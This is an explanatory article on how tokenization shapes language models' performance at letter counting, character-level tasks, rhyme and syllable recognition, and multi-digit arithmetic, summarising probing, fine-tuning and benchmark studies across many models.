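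These results show that some models find counting difficult even without hidden letters, but hidden letters may still add to the difficulty. Datta and colleagues found that the two Qwen2.5 models that counted ten apples correctly were close to guessing at counting letters, even though the answer was never more than three. Hidden letters are an obvious explanation for the difference, but the two models may not really have been counting apples. When Venkatesh replaced the fifth apple with a banana, making the right answer nine, the smaller model still answered ten and the larger one answered eight.

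### Why writing the letters out helps

A model that answers immediately has to recall the letters of each token, compare them with the letter in question and add up the matches, all in one forward pass. Tokenization makes the recall necessary, but the model would still have to add up the matches even if it could see every letter. This is probably why separating the letters helped so little in Xu and Ma's tests. The models no longer had to recall the letters, but they still had to count in a single pass when they answered immediately.

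Writing the letters out deals with both problems. Spelling a word forwards is something most models do well, and they need to recall only one letter at a time. As with ".DefaultCellStyle", later passes can then use the written letters. A model can also keep a running total:

s, t, r (1), a, w, b, e, r (2), r (3), y

At each r, the model only has to add one to the last number it wrote, so it doesn't have to do the whole count in a single pass.

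When Xu and Ma told models to reason before answering, accuracy rose on all four of their tasks, and GPT-4o came close to 100%. Models trained for programming also solved the tasks when asked to write a short Python program, but did badly when answering in ordinary language. Fine-tuning was less reliable. Training Llama 3 on worked examples of letter counting raised its score on that task from 34.6% to 70.4%, but its score for counting the different letters in a word fell from 57.8% to 35.0%.

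Spelling out a word is of little use for counting its letters unless the spelling comes before the answer. Landymore (2026), in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted*, describes a video in which ChatGPT's voice mode says that "seventeen" has three e's. When asked to check, it spells the word with all four e's, then repeats that there are three. Because the model had already given an answer, it may have been more likely to repeat that number than to count the letters it had just listed. An OpenAI employee said that the voice mode was running an older model, GPT-Live-1, and had not passed the question on to a more powerful one.

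### Tables, maps and board games

Few people need a chatbot to count letters, but other tasks depend on single characters too. Hou and colleagues built ten of them, including hiding the digits of a phone number, drawing a table with straight columns and finding five stones in a row on a board for the game Gomoku. A Gomoku board in plain text uses one character per square, and a tokenizer may merge several squares into one token. These are some of the scores:

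| Score (%) | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work out a text from its keystrokes, including backspaces | 0 | 94 | 0 | 100 |
| Hide sensitive numbers | 54 | 96 | 59 | 98 |
| Find diagonal lines in Gomoku | 30 | 81 | 34 | 94 |
| Write or read a cipher | 30 | 43 | 25 | 40 |
| Align the columns of a table | 41 | 24 | 21 | 36 |

DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. Hou and colleagues found that these models often split tokens into single characters in that working, which takes a lot of text. On the Gomoku task, DeepSeek-R1 used about 13,800 tokens and DeepSeek-V3 about 2,200. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 used more than 12,000 tokens repeating itself over a simple row of the board.

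Two different models may differ in more than how much they reason, so a better comparison uses one model with different amounts of reasoning. OpenAI's o4-mini found 42% of the diagonal lines on its lowest reasoning setting and 97% on its highest. Small models gained much less. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model working on DNA and protein sequences performed best at about 2,000 tokens of reasoning and got worse with more.

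Hou and colleagues kept the logic of the tasks simple so that failures would reflect trouble with characters inside tokens, but tokenization may not explain every failure. Comparing two grids square by square requires keeping track of rows and columns, however the text is encoded. The researchers didn't run the same tasks with one token per character, so the results don't separate trouble reading the board from trouble tracking position on it. The cause is especially unclear for table alignment, where DeepSeek-R1 did worse than DeepSeek-V3 despite its extra reasoning.

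### Performance in late 2026

The strongest models now get most simple questions right. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models from leading AI companies on 544 questions that people find easy. The top five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single attempt. Their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to get several closely related questions right on every attempt. Visual perception was involved in 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than with text and symbols. These figures combine twenty kinds of question, so they are only a rough guide to letter counting.

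Larni and colleagues tested open models of different sizes. With four worked examples in the prompt, models with 27 billion parameters or more usually scored at least 90% at giving a string's length, checking whether it contains a letter, recognizing palindromes and picking the longest string. Size made a large difference. Within the Qwen3.5 family, accuracy on string length rose from 69.8% with 2 billion parameters to 88.0% with 9 billion and 95.8% with 27 billion.

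Extra reasoning didn't always help on these easy tasks. Qwen3.6-27B recognized palindromes 95.2% of the time without it and 88.6% with it. Finding the edit distance between two strings, the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one into the other, was harder. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, scored 89%, and no other model scored above 43%.

None of the models could reliably locate characters in a longer text. Larni and colleagues gave them documents of 200 to 500 words and asked for the text between two character positions, such as the 900th and the 920th, which a program can extract with one line of code. The best score was 6.75%. The English documents averaged 2,128 characters, so a model would have to work out the lengths of hundreds of tokens and add them up without a mistake.

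## Rhyme, syllables and the sound of words

A language model faces two obstacles in telling whether words rhyme. First, English spelling only partly records sound. "Cough" and "tough" end in the same four letters but don't rhyme, while "night" and "kite" rhyme despite their different endings. Second, the model receives tokens, which hide even the spelling. A byte-level model would face only the first obstacle.

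Text still contains some evidence about sound. Dictionaries give pronunciations in phonetic symbols, poets put rhyming words at the ends of lines, and a misspelling like "nite" shows how the writer hears the word. A model can learn pronunciations from these clues, much as it learns spellings.

### An early explanation for bad rhymes

When OpenAI let outsiders try GPT-3 in 2020, they found that it wrote good parodies and satire but had improved much less at rhymes and puns. One early tester blamed byte-pair encoding. Words that sound alike often share no tokens, so the model would have to memorize rhyming pairs one by one. GPT-3 seemed to have learned the form of a pun and would set one up, but then choose a word that didn't sound right. The tester predicted that no prompt would make it rhyme fluently and that larger models would be only slightly better.

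GPT-3 solved anagrams better when spaces separated the letters, which fitted this explanation. But separating the letters brought no similar improvement in rhyme, and neither did adding pronunciations in the International Phonetic Alphabet (IPA), a standard set of symbols for speech sounds. Another explanation at the time was that a model writes from left to right and can't revise, so it might reach the end of a line where no rhyming word fits.

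### Pronouncing whole and split words

Suvarna, Khandelwal and Peng (2024), in *PhonologyBench*, tested six models on rhyme, syllables and pronunciation. In the rhyme test, the models had to supply rhymes for 300 words, and an online rhyming dictionary decided which answers counted, including near rhymes. GPT-4 did best but was still about 17% behind people. Counting the syllables in a sentence was much harder. Claude 3 Sonnet was right 55.3% of the time and GPT-4 23.3%, compared with 90% for a human annotator. (The paper's summary gives the gap between models and people as 45%, but these scores put it at about 35 percentage points.)

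In the pronunciation test, the models wrote words in phonetic symbols. GPT-4 got 58.0% of common words right if they were single tokens and 49.2% if the tokenizer split them. Suvarna and colleagues suggest that splitting a word loses information about its sound. But a single token gives less information about spelling than several tokens do, so if hidden letters were the main problem, the single-token words should have been harder. The models may have memorized how those words sound.

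The comparison also used OpenAI's tokenizer to sort the words for all six models, including those with different tokenizers. Claude 3 Sonnet, one of these, had the largest gap, at 64.8% against 47.3%. Words that OpenAI's tokenizer splits are probably longer and less common, which would make them harder for any model.

### Showing a model the letters

Liao and Shi (2026), in *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models*, tested more directly whether hidden letters make rhymes harder to recognize. They collected 200 pairs of words that rhyme and 200 that don't. To keep spelling from revealing the answer, they used only rhyming pairs whose last three letters differ, which excluded pairs like "procrastination" and "verification". They fed each pair to a model and trained a probe to predict whether the words rhyme from the model's internal state at the last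 token.

They then repeated the test with slashes between the letters, so that "boy" became b/o/y and each letter had its own token. They also tested ByT5, a byte-level model that needs no slashes. The table gives the probe's accuracy at different depths in three of the models:

| Accuracy (%) | Input embeddings | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ordinary tokens | 63.4 | 64.7 | 66.1 | 66.2 | 66.0 | 61.6 |
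| GPT-2, slashes | 71.7 | 76.9 | 77.2 | 79.1 | 78.5 | 77.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary tokens | 72.5 | 79.8 | 79.0 | 77.9 | 77.3 | 74.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, slashes | 56.3 | 85.1 | 84.0 | 80.0 | 78.9 | 79.5 |
| ByT5-small | 45.5 | 75.5 | 80.1 | 77.6 | 72.7 | 71.8 |
| Random numbers | 48.8 | 48.7 | 51.7 | 49.3 | 50.2 | 50.8 |

Slashes raised the score at GPT-2's best layer from 66.2% to 79.1%, and at Llama 3.1's from 79.8% to 85.1%. All six models with ordinary tokenizers had a higher best score with slashes, although Mistral 7B gained only about 2 points. ByT5-small, which has 300 million parameters, did about as well as Llama 3.1 did with ordinary tokens, although Llama 3.1 has over 25 times as many parameters.

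However, the scores for the input embeddings suggest a problem with the word pairs. At that stage, attention hasn't brought in information from earlier tokens, so the state at the last token contains nothing about how the first word sounds. The probe can't judge a rhyme from one word, yet it was right 72.5% of the time for Llama 3.1. The rhyming and non-rhyming pairs must differ in some other way, perhaps in how long or common the second word is.

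Part of the gain from slashes may come from the same flaw. GPT-2's input includes each token's position, and with slashes the last position shows how many letters the pair contains. This could explain why GPT-2's score rose by 8 points before any processing. Later layers of other models can also work out length. Slashes may well make a word's sound easier to recover, but testing pairs matched for length and frequency would give a better estimate of how much.

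Liao and Shi asked models directly whether two words rhyme, and putting slashes between the letters didn't reliably help. Xu and Ma similarly found that separating letters didn't help models count them. Models can cope with words split in unusual ways, but they may not have learned to work out sounds from separate letters.

### Training on bytes

Another way to test the effect of tokenization is to train a model on bytes from the start. Belouadi and Eger (2022), in *ByGPT5*, built a byte-level model similar in design to GPT-2. They then trained it and GPT-2 further on the same set of about 660,000 four-line passages of poetry in English and 1.4 million in German. Each passage had labels for its rhyme scheme, its meter (the pattern of stressed and unstressed syllables) and its amount of alliteration. The models then wrote poems to match given labels, and separate classifiers checked the results.

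Every version of ByGPT5 rhymed better than every version of GPT-2 in both languages, by 5% to 20%. The smallest ByGPT5 has 73.5 million parameters, and the smallest GPT-2 has 124 million. The models were about equal on meter. Belouadi and Eger had expected this, because meter depends on syllables, which larger tokens can capture reasonably well.

The two models had also learned from different text before the poetry training, so tokenization may not explain the whole difference. ByT5 and mT5 are a closer match, since both are Google models with similar designs and about 300 million parameters. ByT5 rhymed about 5% better than mT5, which uses larger tokens.

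Four human judges rated ByT5 above the smaller GPT-2 at rhyming in English, although the classifier had scored ByT5 lower. The judges rated ByGPT5 higher still, only slightly behind human poets. GPT-2 had mostly written imperfect rhymes, which the classifier couldn't tell from perfect ones.

The advantage of bytes also depended on the amount of training data. When trained on only 33,000 English passages, every model rhymed 15% to 40% worse than before, and a few of the other models did about as well as ByGPT5. Access to individual letters apparently helps only when a model has enough examples to learn which spellings sound alike.

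Belouadi and Eger also compared ByGPT5 with the early ChatGPT, and their classifier ranked ChatGPT's poem higher in only 15% of pairs. Much of ChatGPT's trouble was that it tended to put rhymes in the wrong places for the requested scheme, so this comparison is weak evidence about whether it could identify words that rhyme.

### Where tokens and syllables divide

Tokenizers often split words in the middle of a syllable. Liao and Shi measure the mismatch with what they call the syllabification–tokenization alignment distance (STAD). A word with *n* + 1 letters has *n* gaps between letters. For each gap *i*, let *b*ᵢ be 1 if the tokenizer splits the word there and 0 if it doesn't, and let *c*ᵢ be the same for a syllable boundary. Then

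STAD = ( |*b*₁ − *c*₁| + … + |*b*ₙ − *c*ₙ| ) / *n*

This is the share of gaps where the two disagree. Llama 3's tokenizer, for example, splits "musical" into "mus" and "ical", but its syllables are "mu", "si" and "cal":

| Gap after | m | u | s | i | c | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syllable boundary | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Token boundary | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Disagreement | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

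They disagree at three of the six gaps, so the STAD is 0.5.

Liao and Shi compared 1,000 aligned words, with a STAD of zero, to 1,000 misaligned words, with a STAD above 0.25. They trained probes to predict the number of syllables and scored them with R², where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. At Llama 3.1's best layer, the probe scored 0.939 on the aligned words and 0.789 on the misaligned ones. The gap was wider for GPT-2, where the probe scored 0.980 on aligned words and 0.732 on misaligned ones at a layer 40% of the way through the model.

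These scores don't show that the models encode more about the sound of aligned words. If the token boundaries match the syllable boundaries exactly, a word has as many tokens as syllables, so a probe can count syllables by counting tokens. In BERT, an older model that includes token positions in its input, the probe scored 0.999 on aligned words from the input embeddings alone. The first layer had not yet run, so the probe is very unlikely to have relied on information about sound.

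Predicting a word's pronunciation is a better test, because the number of tokens doesn't reveal the answer. Here the difference was much smaller, with best scores of 0.387 and 0.349 for Llama 3.1, and Mistral 7B showed no clear trend. The models also did better on aligned words when asked directly for pronunciations or syllable counts, but those words may be easier for other reasons. Misaligned words tend to have more relatives in other languages, such as Czech *muzikál* and Finnish *musikaali* for "musical". Liao and Shi conjecture that these variant spellings lead the tokenizer to split such words badly.

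### Teaching a model to write out sounds

Changing the tokenizer of a finished model is difficult, so Liao and Shi tried fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B to write words in the IPA before answering. When asked whether "cat" and "hat" rhyme, the model would first write /kæt/ and /hæt/, then compare their endings. The training set had 200 examples about rhyme, 500 about counting syllables and 500 about pronunciation. To keep the model from losing its other abilities, Liao and Shi also included 3,000 ordinary conversations, many with a transcription of one or two words added to the answer.

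The model improved on all three tasks when tested on words that weren't in the training examples, even though its tokenizer hadn't changed. Writing the sounds down first helped in the same way as spelling out ".DefaultCellStyle". The model's score on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, fell from 69.9% to 68.8%, and its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 65.3% to 64.4%.

### Choosing the rhyme before writing the line

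The other explanation from 2020 was that a model can't plan ahead for a rhyme. Anthropic, which makes Claude, says its researchers at first guessed that Claude wrote poetry word by word without much forethought. But in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found evidence of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

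The researchers broke the model's internal state into features, patterns of activity that they could often match to a word or idea. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. The planned word therefore also affected the words leading up to it.

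In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers activated the features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half the poems they studied. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the method may have missed the plan.

That result came from one model and a small number of poems. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) looked for the same behavior in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's internal states at the ends of lines that rhyme with "pain", did the same for lines that rhyme with "sick", and subtracted one average from the other. Adding this difference to the model's internal state at the end of a new line changed the rhyme in the line that followed. For example, after a line ending in "brick", Gemma 2 9B wrote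 "enduring sun and rain" instead of "enduring every trick".

Maar and colleagues tested whether models choose earlier words to set up the rhyme. They removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had each model fill in the missing word. All 23 models chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance would predict, even though the remaining text gave them nothing to rhyme with. Models that write one token at a time can therefore plan for a rhyme, and even a model with 1 billion parameters does so to some extent.

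### How well models rhyme now

In Maar and colleagues' tests, larger models generally rhymed more consistently than smaller ones, and versions trained to follow instructions did better than those that weren't. Differences between tokenizers didn't explain these results. The 2020 prediction that larger models would rhyme only slightly better therefore looks wrong, at least for ordinary English couplets. The leading commercial models of late 2026 are much more capable than these open models and probably rhyme at least as well.

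But Maar and colleagues used ten common rhyme groups, such as "-ing" and "-ight", in which most words spell the rhyming sound the same way. A model can do well on these and still have trouble with unusual rhymes or other languages.

Modern Greek spelling records pronunciation much more reliably than English spelling does. A program with a fixed set of rules can work out how almost any Greek word sounds from its letters and accent marks, even though several spellings can stand for one sound, as in *κρίνοι* (lilies) and *κρίνει* (judges). Spelling is therefore a small obstacle in Greek, but tokenization is still a problem because tokens often divide words in the middle of a syllable.

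In *LLMs Got Rhythm?*, Chatzikyriakidis and Natsina (2026) asked eight models to classify Greek rhymes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, at 53.8%. GPT-4o scored 7.7% with a basic prompt and 50.0% when told to reason step by step. Some of the low scores may reflect errors in how the scoring program read the answers. Many of the wrong answers in the published examples are stray words such as "OF" and "BETWEEN", which suggests that the program often picked up the wrong part of a reply.

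The models did worse at writing poems. Chatzikyriakidis and Natsina set 26 tasks, each calling for a specific type of rhyme. Claude Sonnet 3.7 produced a valid poem in one of them (3.8%), and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o produced none. Some of the failed poems rhymed, but not in the required way. One task required different consonants before the stressed vowel, but Claude Sonnet 3.7 rhymed *skliró* (harsh) with *thisavró* (treasure), which both have an r there. Other failures did not rhyme, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5's pairing of *agapó* (I love) with *xéro* (I know).

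The researchers then had a rule-based program check each poem and explain what was wrong, and let the model try again up to 15 times. Claude Sonnet 3.7 now produced valid poems in 73.1% of the tasks, GPT-4o in 42.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 34.6%. Repeated attempts would have raised the scores somewhat even without feedback. Still, the models could often write the requested rhymes once a program checked the sound, even though their tokenization had not changed.

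## Numbers and arithmetic

The value of a digit depends on how many digits follow it. The 9 in 9234567 stands for nine million, and the 9 in 923 stands for nine hundred. If a tokenizer cuts the longer number into 923, 456 and 7, the token 923 has the same embedding in both numbers, so the model has to work out its value from the tokens that come after it.

### How tokenizers split numbers

GPT-3's tokenizer treated numbers like words, so only common strings of digits became tokens. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, found that nearly all three-digit multiples of ten had their own token, while many other three-digit numbers did not. Two numbers of the same length could therefore split in different places. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a tokenizer that keeps 12345 whole but splits 12346 into 123 and 46.

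Most later tokenizers follow a fixed rule:

| Rule | Some models that use it | 9234567 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BPE | GPT-3, GPT-J, Claude 2.1 | varies from number to number |
| One token per digit | Llama 1 and 2, Mistral 7B, Gemma, Qwen | 9, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| Groups of up to three digits, from the left | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-5, Llama 3 | 923, 456, 7 |

Tokenizing digits in groups of up to three represents a long number with about a third as many tokens as single digits do, but it requires 1,110 vocabulary entries (10 + 100 + 1,000) instead of ten. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which models with single-digit tokens were consistently better at arithmetic. Some companies don't disclose how their models tokenize numbers. For example, *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026) notes that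 the tokenizer of Claude Sonnet 4.5 is not public.

A tokenizer could also form groups of three from the right, where people put commas: 9, 234, 567.

### One sum in two groupings

The sum 9234567 + 1876543 = 11111110 shows the difference:

| | From the left | From the right |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 923 456 7 | 9 234 567 |
| Second number | 187 654 3 | 1 876 543 |
| Answer | 111 111 10 | 11 111 110 |

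When digits are grouped in threes from the right, each group in the answer comes from one column and any carry. In 9,234,567 + 1,876,543, the last column gives 567 + 543 = 1110, so the answer ends in 110 and 1 carries over. The middle column gives 234 + 876 + 1 = 1111, which leaves 111 and another carry. The first column gives 9 + 1 + 1 = 11, so the answer is 11,111,110.

When digits are grouped from the left, the answer's groups don't line up with those of the numbers being added, because the answer is one digit longer. Four digits follow 923 and 187, but five follow the first 111 in the answer. The first digit of the answer's second group therefore lines up with the last digits of 923 and 187, and its other two line up with the first two digits of 456 and 654. If the answer had seven digits, like the numbers being added, the groups would line up.

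Grouping digits from the right doesn't remove the need to carry. A model writes the leftmost group first, so it has to compute the carry from the middle column before it can write 11.

### What commas did for GPT-3.5

Singh and Strouse tested the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 on 90 additions of seven- to nine-digit numbers, with eight worked examples in each prompt. They added commas to the numbers to make the tokenizer group digits from the right, since no token contains both a digit and a comma. Accuracy rose from 75.6% to 97.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for GPT-4. Regrouping digits is one way to change how text is encoded for a model that has already been trained.

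Spaces, periods, dollar signs and number signs worked about as well as commas in the same places, even though formats like 8#302#080 are unfamiliar. This suggests that the commas didn't help just because people usually write long numbers with them. The extra tokens could also have helped, by giving the model more forward passes. To test this, Singh and Strouse put separators between the left-to-right groups and, separately, added spaces around the plus and equals signs. Neither change closed the gap with right-to-left grouping, and the left-to-right separators often lowered accuracy.

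They then looked for patterns in the errors, using 1,300 new problems. In 400 of these, the answer had more digits than either number being added, as in the sum above. Without commas, GPT-3.5 got only 8.25% of the 400 right. Apart from two malformed answers, every wrong answer had the first three digits right and the fourth digit wrong. The fourth digit begins the answer's second token, but it depends on digits at the end of the first tokens in the question. The model seems to have been guessing this digit, since its accuracy was close to the 10% expected from random guesses.

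However, misaligned groups don't always cause mistakes. In the other 900 problems, the answer was as long as the longer number, and GPT-3.5 made only 56 mistakes when the numbers were written without commas. Six hundred of these problems added numbers of different lengths, whose groups don't line up from the left. Even if all 56 mistakes were among them, the model got more than 90% of them right. It could apparently add misaligned numbers when the answer's groups matched those of the longer number.

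GPT-3.5 also did nearly as well when the worked examples showed it how to copy out the sum with commas before answering. Using commas only in the answer helped much less. The model could regroup the digits, but it had to write out the new groups before answering.

The gap became much smaller in GPT-4's June 2023 version and grew again in GPT-4 Turbo, which Singh and Strouse assume is a smaller model. They suggest that larger models are better at overcoming awkward groupings.

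### How models represent numbers internally

*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) reports that when language models add numbers incorrectly, they tend to get individual digits wrong. The sum 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 is 833, and a model that gets it wrong is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 834. When Llama 3 8B added four to eight numbers, about 80% of its wrong answers had only one wrong digit, often not the last. A model that handled numbers only as quantities would tend to make errors closer to the right answer. Llama 3 8B makes these digit errors even though it writes 833 as one token, which doesn't show its digits.

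Levy and Geva then trained probes to recover the digits of numbers up to 2,000 from the model's internal states. The probes placed each digit *t* on a circle, so that 9 is next to 0:

( cos(2π*t*/10), sin(2π*t*/10) )

The probes recovered every digit of numbers left out of training 91% of the time for Llama 3 8B and 92% for Mistral 7B, which has a token for each digit. Probes that read the whole number from a single circle succeeded less than 1% of the time, but a circle with 2,000 positions requires far more precision than one with ten. Probes for most other bases scored no more than about 20%, which is better evidence for base 10.

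To test whether Llama 3 uses these circles, Levy and Geva moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle while the model answered prompts such as "375 + 0 =". This should change 375 into 325. The output was exactly the intended number 10% to 15% of the time and close to it about half the time. Swapping in a random number would give the intended one 0.1% of the time. The model therefore makes some use of the circles, though it may also represent numbers in other ways.

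Circles also offer a way to add. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models adding numbers below 100, all of them single tokens. They describe the internal state for a number *a* with a straight line, which gives its size, and pairs of the form

cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*)  for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100

A line and a circle together make a helix. On the circle for *T* = 10, the position depends only on the last digit, with 7 at 252° and 5 at 180°. Adding the angles gives 432°, which is a full turn plus 72°. That is the position of 2, the last digit of 7 + 5 = 12.

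In GPT-J, attention copies the helices of the two numbers to the last token, and later layers combine them into a helix for the sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the model on a sum with one number changed, then inserted the fitted helix for the original number. This restored the original answer about 86% as effectively as inserting the model's actual internal state. For multiplying by 1.5, it was about 66% as effective, so the helix leaves out more of what the model uses for that task.

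In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found that different parts of GPT-2 XL contribute different information about a sum. When the model added 15 and 93, some parts raised the likelihood of all numbers near 108, while others raised the likelihood of even numbers or numbers ending in 8. Together these are enough to pick out 108. Lindsey and colleagues found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that work like entries in an addition table. One responds when the two numbers end in 6 and 9, and makes answers ending in 5 more likely.

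Periodic patterns alone are weak evidence that a model has learned anything useful about numbers. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every language model it examined, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text. An LSTM, an older kind of network, had a stronger pattern than a transformer (the design behind most current language models) trained on the same text. But when a probe tried to read a number's last digit from each model's embeddings, it scored about 0 for the LSTM and 85 for the transformer, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. Experiments that change a model's internal state and check its answer are more convincing.

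Fu and colleagues also found that splitting numbers into several tokens can help a model learn useful structure. They trained models from scratch on addition alone. When numbers had up to nine digits and took several tokens, probes could read last digits from the embeddings almost perfectly in every run. When numbers had up to three digits, and each number and answer was one token, the embeddings varied from run to run and the probes stayed near chance. Unlike single-token sums, longer ones require a model to learn what remains of a column after carrying, as when 1111 left 111 in the sum above.

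### Errors from carrying

To write the 4 in 402, the sum of 147 and 255, a model has to account for the carry from 7 + 5 into the tens and the carry this causes from the tens into the hundreds. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, argue that models look only one digit ahead. That is enough for 147 + 293, because 4 + 9 carries whatever the last digits are. But in 147 + 255 the tens add up to 9, so whether they carry depends on the last digits.

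In addition problems, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B, which have single-digit tokens, made most of their first-digit errors when the tens digits added up to 9. Baeumel and colleagues calculate that looking only one digit ahead would give the right first digit 97.4% of the time, close to Gemma's 97.1% and Mistral's 94.6%. However, they treat all 19 possible sums of two digits as equally likely. A sum of 9 is the most common, arising from 10 of the 100 possible pairs, so the correct figure is about 95%. Gemma's higher score suggests that it sometimes looks further ahead.

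Llama 3 had the same trouble even when its digit groups lined up, as in 111382 + 111634 = 223016, where every number splits into two groups of three. To write 223, the model has to anticipate a carry that starts in the tens and passes through the hundreds. On sums like this, its accuracy dropped sharply on the third digit.

The same weakness may explain the few errors GPT-3.5 made when numbers were written with commas. Of 25 wrong answers, 24 were off by one in the last digit of a token, the digit that receives any carry from the next token. Singh and Strouse found no relationship between accuracy and the number of carries, but carries may be difficult only when the model has to anticipate them across tokens.

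Multiplication shows a similar pattern. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) reports that larger Qwen2.5 models behaved more as if they were doing long multiplication. They often got the last digit right even when the full answer was wrong, and carries lowered their accuracy more than that of smaller models.

### The size of the answer's tokens

Tokenization also determines how much of a number a model must work out before writing the first token. With single-digit tokens, a model can write the 5 of 578 first and work out the 7 and 8 in later forward passes. If 578 is one token, the model must work out all three digits at once. A random guess is right one time in ten among single-digit tokens and one time in a thousand among three-digit tokens.

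Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, trained small models on three-digit addition, tokenizing the question and the answer independently to separate their effects. Models that wrote the answer in single digits learned quickly and reliably, while those that wrote it as one token often failed to learn the task well, even when the question used single digits.

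The question's encoding may matter too. Among the five most accurate versions of each model, those that read single digits and wrote whole numbers averaged 98.9%, while those that used whole numbers for both averaged 85.3%. The models also wrote numbers backwards, last digit first, which removed the need to anticipate carries. This made the experiment cleaner but left out one of the main difficulties of ordinary addition.

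These results complicate comparisons between models, since a difference in arithmetic scores may come partly from how the models tokenize numbers. Baeumel and colleagues checked 120 recent papers on numerical reasoning and found that 83 compared models with different number tokenization without mentioning the difference.

### Long sums, written steps and tools

Newer models can still get very long sums wrong. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, asked several models to add numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer. Most errors were of two kinds. In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one of them had shifted sideways. In a close carry error, it carries when a column adds up to 9, or fails to carry when it adds up to 10. These two kinds explained 87.9% of the errors of Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% of GPT-5's and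 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

Misalignment errors often reflected how the numbers were tokenized. GPT-5 was more accurate on numbers whose length was a multiple of three, where grouping digits from the left or from the right gives the same result. GPT-4o most often shifted a number by three digits, while Gemma 3, which has single-digit tokens, usually shifted it by one, so both shifts were the length of one full token. Single-digit tokens prevent uneven groups, but a model that uses them can still misalign the digits of a long number.

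Close carry errors, which occur in columns where the digits add up to 9 or 10, appeared to be independent of one another. If a model has probability *p* of making this error in each such column, it will add *n* such columns without one with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Two random 50-digit numbers have about ten of these columns, so a model that gets 1% of them wrong would make at least one close carry error in about a tenth of its sums.

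Some models can also multiply without written steps. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested models on arithmetic questions that they had to answer immediately. With ten worked examples in the prompt, Qwen3.5-397B multiplied four-digit numbers correctly 90.6% of the time. But it solved almost none of the problems with five to seven nested operations. Both tasks used the same tokenizer, so the difference probably comes from how many steps the model had to complete before answering.

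Written steps make calculations much easier for a model. *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution* (2026) breaks multiplication into products of single digits, additions of a carry, and steps that pick out a digit or attach one on the left. No step adds more than two digits. The model can also work from right to left and write down each carry before using it, so it no longer has to look ahead.

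A model that can run code can avoid the problem almost entirely. Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution usually wrote a short program to add the numbers and was far more accurate than the other models. It still made some mistakes when it didn't run a program or when it copied the result incorrectly.

### Encodings designed for numbers

Researchers have also tried to give models a better initial representation of numbers. xVal (2023) uses a single token for all numbers and encodes each number's size as a continuous quantity. *A Triadic Suffix Tokenization Scheme for Numerical Reasoning* (2026) argues that this loses the exact digits, which makes xVal unsuitable for exact arithmetic. It proposes keeping digits in groups of three and adding a suffix to each group.

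Other proposals build in the circles that models learn for themselves. FoNE (2025) represents a whole number as a single token made from such periodic features. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) describes an encoder that adds three parts:

num(*x*) = *W*φ(*x*) + MLP(log₁₀(|*x*| + 1)) + sign(*x*)

Here φ(*x*) contains the cosine and sine of 2π|*x*|/*T* for periods *T* from 0.001 to a trillion, each ten times the last. For 567, the pair with period 10 depends on the 7, the pair with period 100 depends on the 67, and so on. *W* is a learned table of weights. The MLP, a small neural network, takes the logarithm and supplies the number's rough size. The last part marks the number as positive or negative. One version of the system replaces the number's text tokens with this embedding, and another adds the embedding to them.

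A better encoding of the question may not be enough if the model still has to compute a multi-digit token of the answer in one pass. *IGC* (Dietz and Klakow, 2025) puts a calculator inside Llama 3.1 8B. A small trained network extracts the digits and the operation from the model's internal state, the calculator computes the exact result, and another network feeds that result back into the model. Without written steps or outside tools, the system scored 98% to 99% on a test of addition, subtraction, multiplication and division with numbers of up to five digits.

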